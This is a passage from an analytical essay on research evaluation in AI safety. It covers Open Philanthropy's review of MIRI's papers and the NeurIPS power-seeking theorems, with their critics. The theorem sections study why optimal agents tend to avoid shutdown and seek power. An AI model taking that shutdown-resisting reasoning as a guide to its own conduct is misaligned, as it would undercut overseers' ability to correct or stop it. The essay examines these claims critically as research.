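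One adviser argued that the standard in *Inductive Coherence* measures how powerful a reasoner will eventually become, which has little to do with safety. A system that misses some patterns can be safe if its uncertainty estimates are accurate. But the standard allows a system to be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct the mistake after more computation. The adviser preferred research like double Q-learning, a change to a popular training method that reduces its tendency to overestimate how good a situation is.

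Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile, but thought other machine learning researchers would do it anyway. He traced the disagreement to two other questions, which a better proof would not have settled because neither was mathematical. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning very capable systems without a principled understanding of how they reason, and he thought basic research had a better chance of changing what kind of advanced AI people build first.

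### The $500,000 grant

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. Its doubts about the research were the main reason it declined to give $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It still made a grant for several reasons. Few people were clearly qualified to assess the work, and Christiano, who had thought about the relevant topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. Supporting MIRI would also add to the number and variety of people working on AI risk. Finally, Open Philanthropy wanted to recognise MIRI's early role in explaining the alignment problem, which it thought few others were discussing in depth in 2001.

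Part of the $500,000 grant was payment for taking part in the evaluation. MIRI's senior staff had put several times as much effort into the process as nonprofits usually did when they received "participation grants" from the charity evaluator GiveWell. Open Philanthropy felt that MIRI should have one too, but said this would not justify the full amount. It didn't say what share was for the time spent. Such a payment can reduce the pressure to impress if applicants know they will receive it whatever the reviewers conclude. They can then spend weeks explaining an unfamiliar idea instead of picking whatever looks strongest at a glance. But MIRI's payment was part of a larger grant that depended on Open Philanthropy's opinion of it, so the case gives little evidence about how well such payments work.

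Open Philanthropy also used the size of the grant as a signal. It thought people could make a case for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and it chose the amount it felt would best convey its attitude to MIRI. To renew the grant after two years, it would probably want a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" for the relevance of the research, good results from a newer machine learning agenda, or some other positive impact. Open Philanthropy was asking for legible output, but it wanted evidence of relevance rather than harder theorems.

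### Which papers MIRI might have sent

Soares forecast that the most likely response to both *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* would be "meh", with probabilities of 60% and 57%, so it is unlikely that MIRI chose them to impress outsiders. He considered the two papers a single result, whose value was in showing that two natural approaches to logical uncertainty conflict. Open Philanthropy had them reviewed separately.

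His prediction for the HOL paper was less accurate. He gave it only a 10% chance of a "good" verdict, but it had the best reception of all the papers. An applicant who wants to choose the most impressive papers has to predict which ones will impress reviewers, and even a careful applicant may not be able to.

In a message written before the reviews, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior researcher, said that useful safety techniques would probably have very simple cores, which any reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem would think obvious. He thought a MIRI solution that looked hard, like the "costly signals of intelligence" people produce to look impressive, was a sign that MIRI was still confused about the subject. This preference for simplicity is nearly the opposite of the motive in Spence's model. It was also convenient for an organisation about to submit results it expected reviewers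 to find easy, though Soares, who published the message, presented it as background on MIRI's research strategy.

The dispute continued during MIRI's autumn 2016 fundraiser. Gregory Lewis, a critic of MIRI in the effective altruism community (people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good), argued that the review process had been about as fair to MIRI as anyone could ask. Lewis thought that if Dewey was still unconvinced after 100 hours, the most likely explanation was that the research wasn't very good. Lewis was also surprised that MIRI had not sent the papers that were best by academic standards.

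Soares called it an honest miscommunication. Open Philanthropy had asked for MIRI's most important results of 2015, and he had sent what he thought they were. He wrote that he might have sent two others if he had been choosing for "technical impressiveness and non-obviousness". One was a paper by Andrew Critch on cooperation between programs that can reason about each other. The other solved a game theory problem about whether players who learn from experience can include each other among the possibilities they consider. Soares gave the game theory result at least a 40% chance of a "good" verdict. MIRI had in fact sent it, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet the other selection criteria.

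Lewis replied that the value of unusual formal insights was "pretty illegible on its own", and that MIRI needed to convert it into tangible accomplishments, such as good papers, the respect of others in the field and contact with industry. He thought this would persuade sceptics, and was probably also how the insights would have any effect. His advice is reasonable for a donor who can't check the work, but it also creates pressure that might lead to mathiness, since papers and esteem are easier to show than relevance. A MIRI staff member had already told him that the institute planned to publish more in leading venues, but did not want to recreate academia's "publish-or-perish" incentive. Avoiding that incentive was part of the reason for doing such research at a nonprofit.

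MIRI had some reason to worry about how donors would respond. Partway through the exchange, with four days left in the fundraiser, Soares noted that donations were well below what he had expected from past fundraisers, and he wondered whether donors had misread Open Philanthropy's intentions. The fundraiser raised $589,248 from 251 donors towards a goal of $750,000, and later donations made up the difference. Nobody established whether the review had affected donations.

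### One enthusiastic reader and the 2017 grant

MIRI released the logical induction paper in September 2016, within days of announcing the grant. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the money was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget, provided it could raise the rest elsewhere.

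Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for increasing its support sooner than it had expected. The first was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. The field generally considered this researcher outstanding, as did at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was nearly as excited about MIRI's technical work. The second reason was that it had made several more grants in the area, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like too strong an endorsement.

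The balance of its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. But it now thought there was a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different the work was from other safety research.

How much weight one enthusiastic review deserves depends partly on how many people the funder consulted. Suppose each expert has a 10% chance of being very impressed by a result of little value. If a funder asks ten experts independently, the chance that at least one will be very impressed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people had given an opinion on logical induction. It said that it would not normally make a comparable grant to any lab based on such a review alone, and that the review mattered because of what it already thought of MIRI's thoughtfulness,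 values and record.

Earlier in 2017, Dewey had explained his own doubts about MIRI's attempts to describe good reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way, which included its work on logical uncertainty. He thought there was about a 10% chance that this work, if it reached maturity, would significantly help people build aligned AI. He knew of no case in which such a complete description had been used to fix or prevent problems in a real AI system. He also thought that training AI to reason in ways humans approve of was more promising, and that if it succeeded, MIRI's approach might have little to add.

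He counted it against the approach that few AI researchers supported it, but recognised that this could mislead. He believed MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, and attributed its limited uptake among professional philosophers to social factors and poor communication. He found that explanation less likely for the AI research, since the reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and some had praised the HOL paper. Even at 10%, he was keen to fund some of the work because few others would, but was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

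### Did the reviewers see past the formalism?

The HOL paper is the best test of whether reviewers mistook difficulty for relevance, because they thought it was difficult. One adviser considered it the most impressive MIRI work he or she knew of, but still rated it less promising than usual for safety, since future AI systems would probably rely more on rules of thumb than on proofs. The other adviser called it fairly typical. Neither treated its difficulty as evidence of relevance. One would hope for this from evaluators with technical training, and it fits Eriksson's result for readers with technical degrees.

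The other two papers are weaker evidence, because reviewers thought both were easy and of doubtful relevance. Reviewers also did not always separate the two judgements. The adviser who reviewed *Asymptotic Convergence* rated its promise low partly because it lacked "enough of a technical contribution", even though the question was about safety. An easy result can be relevant, as Yudkowsky had argued.

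Soares thought something like this had happened. He told Lewis that the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* had taken less than a week, and that the hard part was noticing, as Garrabrant did, that reasoners need two separate abilities and that the obvious way of achieving each interferes with the other. In his view, reviewers had mostly assessed how hard it was to turn those ideas into theorems. If he was right, they undervalued the papers because the mathematics looked too simple, which is the opposite of being fooled by mathiness. One adviser did say that the conflict between the two approaches might be more interesting than the paper. Logical induction later impressed at least one outstanding researcher, which gives Soares's argument some support.

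The review also took twelve reviewers and some 100 hours of a programme officer's time for a $500,000 funding decision, far more effort than small, fast grants can support. Soares still felt that he had failed to explain himself. Midway through, a summary by Dewey showed that Dewey had understood many points quite differently from how Soares meant them. Dewey had begun by asking which specific failures in AI systems the research would prevent. Soares tried to answer, and later regretted not saying at once that MIRI did not choose its problems that way.

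### Did a theorem move money?

In 2017, Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI by $750,000 a year and credited much of the change to a review of a theorem. A researcher who read only the announcement could reasonably conclude that a clean formal result would help win a similar grant, and would have reason to look for one that a famous researcher might admire.

The details fit this reading less well. MIRI had the logical induction result before the 2016 decision, and the result grew out of a problem that Soares had described publicly that April, so the larger grant cannot have prompted it. Christiano and Dewey had reviewed the result before that decision, but Open Philanthropy still declined to give the larger amount, saying it would remain very uncertain until MIRI had written the result up. It gave the larger grant after MIRI had written the paper and a person whose judgement Open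 Philanthropy trusted had praised it. The funder was relying more on that reader's reputation than on how the mathematics looked. Relying on a reader guards against mathiness if the reader has followed the proofs and thought about their relevance, but it favours applicants who can get the attention of famous people.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Soares as writing that most of MIRI's results would stay internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. If MIRI had concluded that theorems bring in money, one would expect it to have published more of them instead. Its funding continued to grow. Open Philanthropy granted it another $2.65 million over two years in 2019, then $7.7 million in 2020. MIRI (2020) calculated that it would receive $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy over the next two years, about 60% of its expected budget.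 A committee had set the size of both grants by combining its members' judgements, and Open Philanthropy said that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. The praise for logical induction may still have influenced the committee, but its support clearly did not depend on a steady supply of new public theorems.

The case provides much less evidence about other applicants. No published record identifies one who added formalism to a proposal because of what happened to MIRI. To find out whether any did, somebody would need to compare proposals from before and after 2017, or ask the people who wrote them. Lewis, at least, drew a lesson about MIRI itself. He had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable. He lost, and the winner directed the money to MIRI.

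MIRI says that from 2017 to 2020 it focused on research that needed more engineering. In 2024 it made public communication and policy its top priority. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI attributed this change to growing pessimism that anyone would solve alignment in time, and to somewhat greater hope for international agreements to halt frontier AI development. Neither reason was a judgment of logical induction. AI has since advanced through deep learning, however, the case in which Open Philanthropy's advisers had expected the work to be least useful. Still, one MIRI employee, speaking personally in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" for its time and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI.

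The team had left by then. MIRI considered keeping it as an independent group with separate funding, but decided to part ways (MIRI, 2024). Abram Demski, a co-author of *Inductive Coherence*, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He had spent much of his research time that year on the decision to close the team, and then on applying for grants and looking for work.

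## The power-seeking theorems at NeurIPS, 2021 to 2022

Open Philanthropy chose MIRI's reviewers and asked some of them directly about safety. Alignment researchers at universities more often have to satisfy the reviewers of machine learning conferences, who judge papers on all kinds of topics. In 2021 and 2022, NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, accepted two papers with theorems about whether AI agents would tend to seek power. Critics, defenders and the lead author have since publicly debated what the theorems establish. Their arguments let us ask which of the papers' faults came from the conference.

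### What NeurIPS asks of theory

In 2021, NeurIPS limited papers to nine pages, not counting references and appendices. It asked reviewers to consider originality, technical quality, clarity and significance. It also asked authors to state on a checklist whether the claims in the abstract and introduction matched the paper's scope, and whether they had described its limitations. For theoretical work, they also had to say whether they had stated all their assumptions and included complete proofs.

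A paper on AI safety can pass all of these checks without explaining whether its theorems are relevant to the problem that motivates them. A reviewer could raise this under "significance", but a result can matter to machine learning researchers regardless of its relevance to safety. The page limit may also contribute to this omission. Proofs can go in an appendix, but definitions and theorems have to stay in the main text, so an author short of space will be tempted to cut examples and explanations of when a theorem applies.

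None of this establishes that theorems help a paper get accepted. The experiments on lay readers and AI reviewers did not involve conference committees, and Lipton's story about adding equations is a single anecdote. Comparing the acceptance rates of papers with and without theorems wouldn't settle the question, because authors who write theorems also differ in training and choice of subject. The history of one paper can't settle it either, but it does show what readers objected to and what the author changed.

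### Shutdown with three outcomes

Many AI safety researchers expect capable agents to seek power because staying switched on and controlling resources would help with almost any goal. This idea, known as instrumental convergence, goes back to essays by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. Sceptics replied that it projects human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute with proofs. Alexander Turner, then a PhD student at Oregon State University, revised the paper with his co-authors several times before NeurIPS accepted it, and again afterwards.

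The 2021 theorems are about Markov decision processes (MDPs), a standard model in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

A small example illustrates the main idea. An agent can shut down, which leads permanently to outcome A, or continue and then choose between outcomes B and C. If the rewards for the three outcomes are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, shutting down is optimal only when A has the highest reward. This happens with probability 1/3, so continuing is optimal with probability 2/3.

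The result does not depend on uniform rewards. Any three different numbers, such as 0, 0.95 and 1, can be assigned to the outcomes in six ways. A gets the highest number in two of them, so continuing is optimal in the other four. The general proof relies on the fact that, whenever A is the best outcome, exchanging the rewards of A and B gives a reward function that favours continuing. Each arrangement that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner that favours continuing, so the arrangements favouring shutdown can never outnumber the others. When Turner and colleagues write that something holds for "most" reward functions, they mean that, for any set of rewards, it holds in at least as many arrangements as it fails in.

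They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to get what a reward function rewards:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 measuring how much the agent values later rewards. V* is the largest total reward the agent can collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the example, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number, and the state after continuing has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

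The theorems extend this reasoning to environments with many states. Roughly, suppose that two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and that one set contains a relabelled copy of the other. Then the action that leads to the larger set tends to be optimal and to give the agent more power. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" screen, whereas staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities open. Most reward functions, even ones unrelated to the game's score, would therefore favour staying alive.

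Working out the mathematics also corrected a mistake. Turner introduced the theory in a 2019 LessWrong post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, which originally claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power. Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah told him that he had misinterpreted one of his results. An appendix to the paper gives a small counterexample in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The move to the higher-power state is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

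### When a choice can misfire

Now suppose that the agent's choice between B and C succeeds only 90% of the time and otherwise produces the other outcome, while shutting down still works every time. Continuing is worth 0.9 times the better reward plus 0.1 times the worse one. A's reward is uniform between 0 and 1, so the probability that it falls below this value is just the average of the value:

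0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.63

The tendency to continue is almost as strong as before, but the theorem no longer applies. It requires that relabelling the outcomes turn the result of shutdown into exactly something that continuing can lead to. Shutdown leads to A for certain. Continuing can now lead only to 90–10 mixtures of B and C, and no relabelling can turn a certain outcome into a mixture.

The theorem's conclusion can also fail. Suppose the rewards are 0, 0.95 and 1. If A has the 0.95, continuing is worth 0.9, so shutting down is better. Shutdown is then optimal in four of the six arrangements instead of two. The same happens whenever the middle reward lies in the top tenth of the gap between the lowest and the highest, as it does in one in ten sets of uniform random rewards. This small chance of error hardly changes the average, but it breaks a guarantee that was supposed to hold for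 every reward function.

In their January 2023 revision, Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the required match hard to achieve, and say they expect their main conclusions to generalise beyond the cases they proved. The example supports this expectation for uniform rewards.

### Ofer's objections

The most persistent critic was a LessWrong commenter called Ofer, who wrote in 2021 that he had probably spent more than 40 hours on the paper. He had three main complaints.

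One criticism was that the definitions were too many and too interdependent. He counted about 19 nontrivial definitions that a reader needed in order to understand what the theorems claimed. (The main text of the 2023 revision has 22 numbered definitions.) In a comment on Turner's post, he wrote that instrumental convergence was "a very simple idea" that he understood well, but that he had failed to understand the paper after spending hours on it.

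He also complained that the paper gave no reasonably simple description of the environments its main claim covered, and no argument that they were worth proving things about. He offered Pac-Man as a test. If even one ghost moves at random, no policy can guarantee any particular final state except by dying, so the exact match disappears. The example above has the same problem.

Another of his tests was a one-way street, where the agent can stay in its current state or move one step on. The last state amounts to shutdown. Staying at the start keeps every option open, yet most reward functions favour moving on. Turner answered that agents would still tend not to end up in the last state. Both were right: with four states and uniformly distributed rewards, moving on from the first state is optimal with probability 3/4, but the agent ends up in the last state with probability only 1/4. They disagreed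 about which of these facts a reader would expect from the statement that optimal policies tend to seek power.

Ofer's remaining complaint was that informal claims made the theorems look more impressive than they were. An early version of the paper described one theorem as proof that farsighted agents would usually acquire resources. By 2021 the paper presented that claim as a conjecture. Ofer thought the title could still suggest that the paper proved a core argument for existential risk from AI, and that nobody should cite the paper for that. He later wrote that readers would find it very hard to tell what the theorems proved, though he wasn't denying that they proved something useful.

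### Turner's replies and Shimi's defence

Turner disagreed with almost all of this, or thought Ofer was attacking claims the paper did not make. The paper states that its results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power", and warns that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks give an agent only partial information. Turner said the paper hedged more carefully than most work he knew of. He thought Ofer's warning about citations would have been useful a year earlier, when the paper was very different.

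He also defended the theory as a tool he used regularly, saying that when he imagined a new environment, he could almost always reason about it with the theorems. He compared asking why anyone should prove things about this class of environments to asking why he had bought a hammer that he already used and that worked well.

When Ofer asked which condition the one-way street violated, Turner wrote out the general principle in a couple of sentences. He conceded on this one point, agreeing that the paper needed to state the principle and did not. He said he had concentrated on survival because a dead agent can't do anything else, so survival meets the condition automatically. That way he did not have to use limited page space to explain the condition's subtleties.

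The theory was useful to its inventor, which is some evidence that the formalism has real value. But Ofer was worried about other readers, and Adam Shimi's experience is better evidence about them. In *Alex Turner's Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering*, Shimi described spending a month on Turner's research. He called the account of power "a great example of good deconfusion" because it replaced a vague idea with a simple definition, used only basic mathematical notions, and opened up the question of whether competence necessarily involves seeking power. Afterwards he could explain the central result and comment on new ones.

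But Shimi asked Turner questions while reading and then had calls with him to correct his own mistakes. He also read hardly any of the proofs. His experience suggests that the theory is coherent and that people can learn it, but it is weaker evidence that the paper explains the theory well. In a comment on Shimi's post, Turner himself pointed out that the paper was unclear about which results needed bounded rewards, since it mentioned this only in a footnote.

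Other readers of Turner's post questioned how much the theorems implied about safety. John Wentworth praised the definition of power but thought an MDP was the wrong model, because it treats the whole world as a single state without parts. That makes it hard to talk about resources, or about several agents competing for them. Turner agreed. Another commenter observed that the same theorems could be presented as good news. If optimal agents keep their options open, they should tend to avoid irreversible changes, which is what people want from a safe system. The commenter expected two people with different opinions about alignment to draw different conclusions from the bare theorems. Turner replied that agents keep their options open in order to reach a good outcome, so they do eventually use them up. Even so, if the mathematics doesn't settle whether the results are alarming or reassuring,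 readers must be getting that judgment from the prose around it.

### The 2022 sequel

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), also accepted by NeurIPS, Turner and his PhD supervisor Prasad Tadepalli dropped the first paper's assumptions that the agent is optimal and sees the whole state of the world. Their results depend instead on whether the decision-making process is retargetable, meaning roughly that changing one of its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

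In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, a process has a setting from 1 to 6, and it picks A if the setting is 1 and B otherwise. The process is retargetable because changing the setting from 1 to any other number switches its choice to B, and it picks B in five settings out of six. A process that always picks A is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Turner and Tadepalli showed that retargetable processes lead, for most settings, to the larger set of outcomes. Since staying alive leaves more outcomes open than dying does, such processes tend to seek power.

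The sequel deals with two limits that the first paper acknowledged. It also replaces an unrealistic assumption with a question that researchers could investigate in real systems, namely how easily training could have pointed the system at something else. However, no theorem could fully cover the version of the example in which choices misfire, because most arrangements favour shutdown when the rewards are 0, 0.95 and 1.

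### Turner's change of mind

In May 2023, Turner added a note to the top of his 2019 post calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do, and he expected it to harm the intuitions of readers who had not already absorbed his later argument that reward is not the optimisation target.

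In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by rewarding some of its behaviour. The reward strengthens whatever produced that behaviour. This doesn't imply that the trained system will pursue reward or whatever the reward function measures. The 2021 paper treats the reward function as the agent's goal and analyses what behaviour would best achieve it. If trained systems do not pursue their reward functions, knowing what most reward functions favour reveals little about what those systems will do.

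In 2024, Turner wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the first paper so it would stop misleading people about how relevant optimal policies are to predicting the results of training. He was still proud of both papers. He thought the sequel made the same mistake to a lesser degree and was the better paper for explaining the risk to other machine learning researchers.

Ofer's complaints were mostly about clarity and how widely the theorems apply within MDPs, while Turner came to doubt whether the MDP setting resembles AI training closely enough. A clearer paper with a simple condition for every theorem would not have resolved Turner's doubt.

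### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad discussed the theorems in a 2024 working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and again in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He argues that even if power is useful to agents with many different goals, it does not follow that they would pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for existential risk needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

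Thorstad makes three objections to using the theorems for this purpose. The first is that resisting shutdown is different from seeking to disempower people. Resistance to shutdown would make an agent that was already trying to take over harder to stop, but it is no reason to think that an agent would try. Turner and colleagues connect the two with a conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They agree with Thorstad that this connection is unproved, and write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking power in their sense disempowers others.

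His next objection is more original. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. The theorems' logic implies that agents would now tend to enter Dreamland. In the three-outcome example, replacing A with ten Dreamland states would reduce the probability that continuing is optimal from 2/3 to 1/6. If agents would behave this way, the danger is easy to remove. More plausibly, a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. In that case, the number of states doesn't determine what the agent does, and counting one state for shutdown against two for continuing also proves little.

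A LessWrong commenter made a similar point, noting that a modeller can add a record of past actions to each state, which leaves the agent's situation unchanged but can give every state the same power. A defender of the theory accepted this and replied that instrumental convergence would not apply in such a model without restrictions on the reward functions. That reply seems right, and it suggests how to answer Thorstad. Ordinary goals depend on features of the world, such as how many paperclips it contains, and an agent that keeps running can affect those features in more ways than one that counts sheep. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about what agents care about, which a count of states can't provide.

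Thorstad's last objection is that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about how the agent will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes someone who would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Likewise, training is not a random draw from all the arrangements of a reward function. Turner and colleagues had already noted that their count gives every arrangement equal weight although some may be more likely in practice, and that developers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they may find it hard. How reliably training produces the intended values remains in dispute, and neither the theorems nor Thorstad's analogy can settle it.

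Philosophers have continued formal work on the question. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends an "important kernel of truth" in the idea of instrumental convergence, and aims to state it more precisely than the original essays and more generally than the theorems. It concludes that power, on several definitions, is useful for a wide range of goals. But it finds that in many situations none of an agent's options counts as giving more power than another, so the result doesn't help predict what the agent will do.

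### Mathiness, modelling limits and the conference

Most of the formalism in the 2021 paper passes the deletion test. Without the proofs, we would have little reason to believe that the same tendency holds for every reward function in environments with thousands of states. Turner's first, informal version of the claim was false, and it took a formal counterexample to show how it could fail. Ofer did not dismiss the theorems as decoration because they are hard to follow, which would have been a mistake.

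The claim that real AI systems would resist being switched off is about as credible without the theorems, because the three-outcome example already conveys the intuition and the theorems do not cover learned systems. Using the theorems to lend authority to this broader claim is mathiness. The clearest example is in Turner's 2019 post, which concluded that avoiding shutdown is useful for most goals "in any MDP representing a real-world task and containing a shutdown state", although the theorems require much more than a shutdown state.

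The paper contains milder cases. Turner and colleagues write that their theorems "apply to stochastic environments" (ones that involve chance). This is literally true because their definitions allow for chance, but chance often prevents the exact match that the theorems need. They write that a corollary "proves" that optimal policies tend to avoid immediate death in Pac-Man, but don't mention there that it matters whether the ghosts move at random. They also conclude that many real-world environments have the necessary symmetries, but offer only examples and no systematic evidence. The word "power" can also mislead. As Thorstad observes, an agent seeks power in their sense when it puts itself in the best position to benefit humanity or save the whales. But they define the term openly and state the main caveats, so a careful reader can avoid being misled.

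The restriction to optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments is an ordinary modeling limitation. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" states it, and the sequel relaxes much of it. The theorem also fails when actions can fail to have their intended effect, but this too is an ordinary limitation because the tendency largely survives. Treating the reward function as the agent's goal is harder to classify. Each definition works as intended, and many researchers made the same assumption at the time. Still, "goal" means a mathematical object in the theorems and what a trained system wants in the discussion of risk. Romer complained about this kind of gap between words and symbols, and here it affects the paper's relevance more than anything Ofer found.

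Only one fault has a documented link to the conference. Turner said he left out an explanation of when the theorems apply because space was limited. Limited space only partly accounts for the omission, since his comment to Ofer stated the principle in a couple of sentences, and the 2023 revision fits a version of it into a short passage about an agent at a fork in the road. The large number of definitions may suit a venue that expects complete assumptions and proofs, but there is no evidence that reviewers asked for them. Turner has said he started the project in 2019 because he felt sure that instrumental convergence ought to be provable.

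Peer review may even have made the paper more careful. According to Turner, an earlier submission to NeurIPS received two extremely positive reviews and one very negative one, and he fixed the real shortcomings that the negative review identified. He published his least guarded claims on a forum, where he didn't need reviewers' approval.

Acceptance gave the work a standing that a blog post would not have had. Turner had decided not to send his arguments to prominent sceptics such as Yann LeCun until they had passed peer review. A DeepMind researcher later told him that, for colleagues in machine learning, a formal NeurIPS paper was a much better reference than Omohundro's essay. Both had good reasons, but a busy colleague may take acceptance as an endorsement of the broad claim about AI systems, when the conference's questions were mainly about the narrow one. The Alignment Journal, a newer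 venue, is trying a different design in which it publishes reviews. Some later authors have been careful to distinguish the two claims. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites the theorem to support its own argument, but specifies that the result concerns optimal policies and most, not all, reward functions, and mentions Turner's later doubts.

In 2022, Turner wrote that during his PhD he had worried about upvotes on LessWrong, about winning arguments there, and about leaving himself open to a comment that would tear a post apart. Conference reviewers are not prominent in his account of what influenced him. He also thought he should have stopped working on power-seeking much earlier, and that he had stayed with comfortable problems partly because it felt good to prove new theorems.

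## Votes, standing and AI-written theory on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

The upvotes that Turner worried about add up to a score called karma, which LessWrong keeps for every post, comment and user. Posts with more karma stay on the front page for longer. A user's karma comes from votes on everything they have written, and the more karma they have, the more their own votes count. People whose earlier writing was popular therefore have more influence over what others read.

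Moderators also curate a few posts, featuring them on the front page and emailing them to subscribers. The same team runs the Alignment Forum, which anyone can read but only approved members can post to directly. Members' posts appear on both sites, and a member or moderator can promote other people's posts from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum. For an independent researcher, karma, curation and membership are among the few marks of standing that don't require a job or a publication.

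A reader who can't follow a proof can abstain from voting, go by the introduction and the author's reputation, or copy the votes already cast. Suppose 60 people read a post containing a theorem, and only four understand it well enough to see that it doesn't support the post's main claim. Each of the four casts a strong downvote worth six points. The post ends up at −24 if the other 56 readers abstain, but at +4 if half of them are impressed and give it one point each.

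Abstaining protects against mathiness, but it also lowers the scores of good mathematics. If the theorem is relevant and the four experts each give it an ordinary upvote, the post gets 4 points, while an informal essay that half of the 60 readers upvote gets 30. A low score for a formal post may just mean that few people felt able to judge it.

### The charge against the forums

A commenter on a LessWrong post about academia and industry by David Krueger, an academic AI safety researcher, listed four things that a field rewards when it has neither rigor nor metrics. They were using mathematics that impresses people but is "too low-level to yield a useful claim", relying too much on complicated philosophical insights without empirical work, inventing new research directions and terminology, and winning the approval of insiders.

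The commenter started from the idea that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum lack machine learning's standards of rigor and so work like a dysfunctional social science, in which trends, personality and celebrity decide which research people praise. The description of social science is hearsay, which the commenter introduced with "I've heard". The commenter gave no examples of posts that had benefited from impressive mathematics. The comment also suggested that the problem is mitigated because most people in the field think AI safety is the most important research question, and would not publish something just for their careers if it drew attention away from more promising work. This is plausible, but it offers little protection against sincere researchers who overrate their own theorems.

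A lack of standards can't fully explain mathiness. Romer found it in economics journals, and Lipton and Steinhardt found it in machine learning papers, although both fields have peer review and machine learning has plenty of benchmarks. The discussion of Krueger's post included a citation of Lipton and Steinhardt's paper and a prediction that the forums would soon reproduce many of the same failures, but nobody in the discussion tested that prediction.

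### What the votes can show

Published comparisons of the karma of formal and informal posts are hard to find. A fair comparison would have to control for subject and for the author's reputation, which can attract votes regardless of a post's quality. LessWrong's annual review, in which users reassess posts that are at least a year old, might help. If posts get undeserved votes for containing mathematics, formal posts should do worse in the review than informal posts that had the same karma beforehand. But this test could miss undeserved votes, because readers who couldn't check a proof when it was posted usually can't check it a year later.

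One anecdote counts against the charge that readers simply reward impressive mathematics. A doctoral student at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute complained to fellow effective altruists that hardly anyone had discussed one of his papers from a leading conference on AI theory. The paper proved that a particular agent, with one parameter set high enough, will not aim to kill everyone but will still reach at least human-level intelligence. The Alignment Forum post about it had 22 upvotes and one comment. A theorem with that conclusion should have done much better if the charge were true. However, the most upvoted reply to his complaint disputed parts of his account, and readers may have ignored the theorem because they doubted its relevance.

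A score of about 20 is weak evidence of a post's quality on its own. In 2026 a LessWrong moderator reported seeing posts that were clearly AI-generated slop reach roughly that score.

The student had a broader objection to treating votes and comments as peer review. Many commenters are not experts, and they can't prevent publication, so authors take their concerns less seriously. If an author and a critic are still arguing after six rounds of replies, the post stays up and almost nobody reads the argument. Turner made his least guarded claims about power-seeking on a forum, which gives the student some support. But Ofer and other forum users also volunteered to examine Turner's work closely, which an obscure author can't count on.

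### A comparison with continental philosophy

In 2026 a newcomer to agent foundations who had studied French philosophy at college wrote on LessWrong that some work in the field had given them the same feeling as reading Jacques Lacan, a psychoanalyst who used symbols, graphs and equations to write about the self and desire. Puzzling these out can be fun and makes readers feel clever, but the newcomer thought they lent a pretence of rigor to claims with little connection to evidence.

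The main mathematical example was Andrew Critch's series of posts on "boundaries". Critch used everyday cases, such as an employee who keeps work separate from private life, and later formalised the idea with a version of a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. The newcomer liked the concept but worried that Critch had tried to "turn metaphor into math" and had made an inherently approximate idea too precise.

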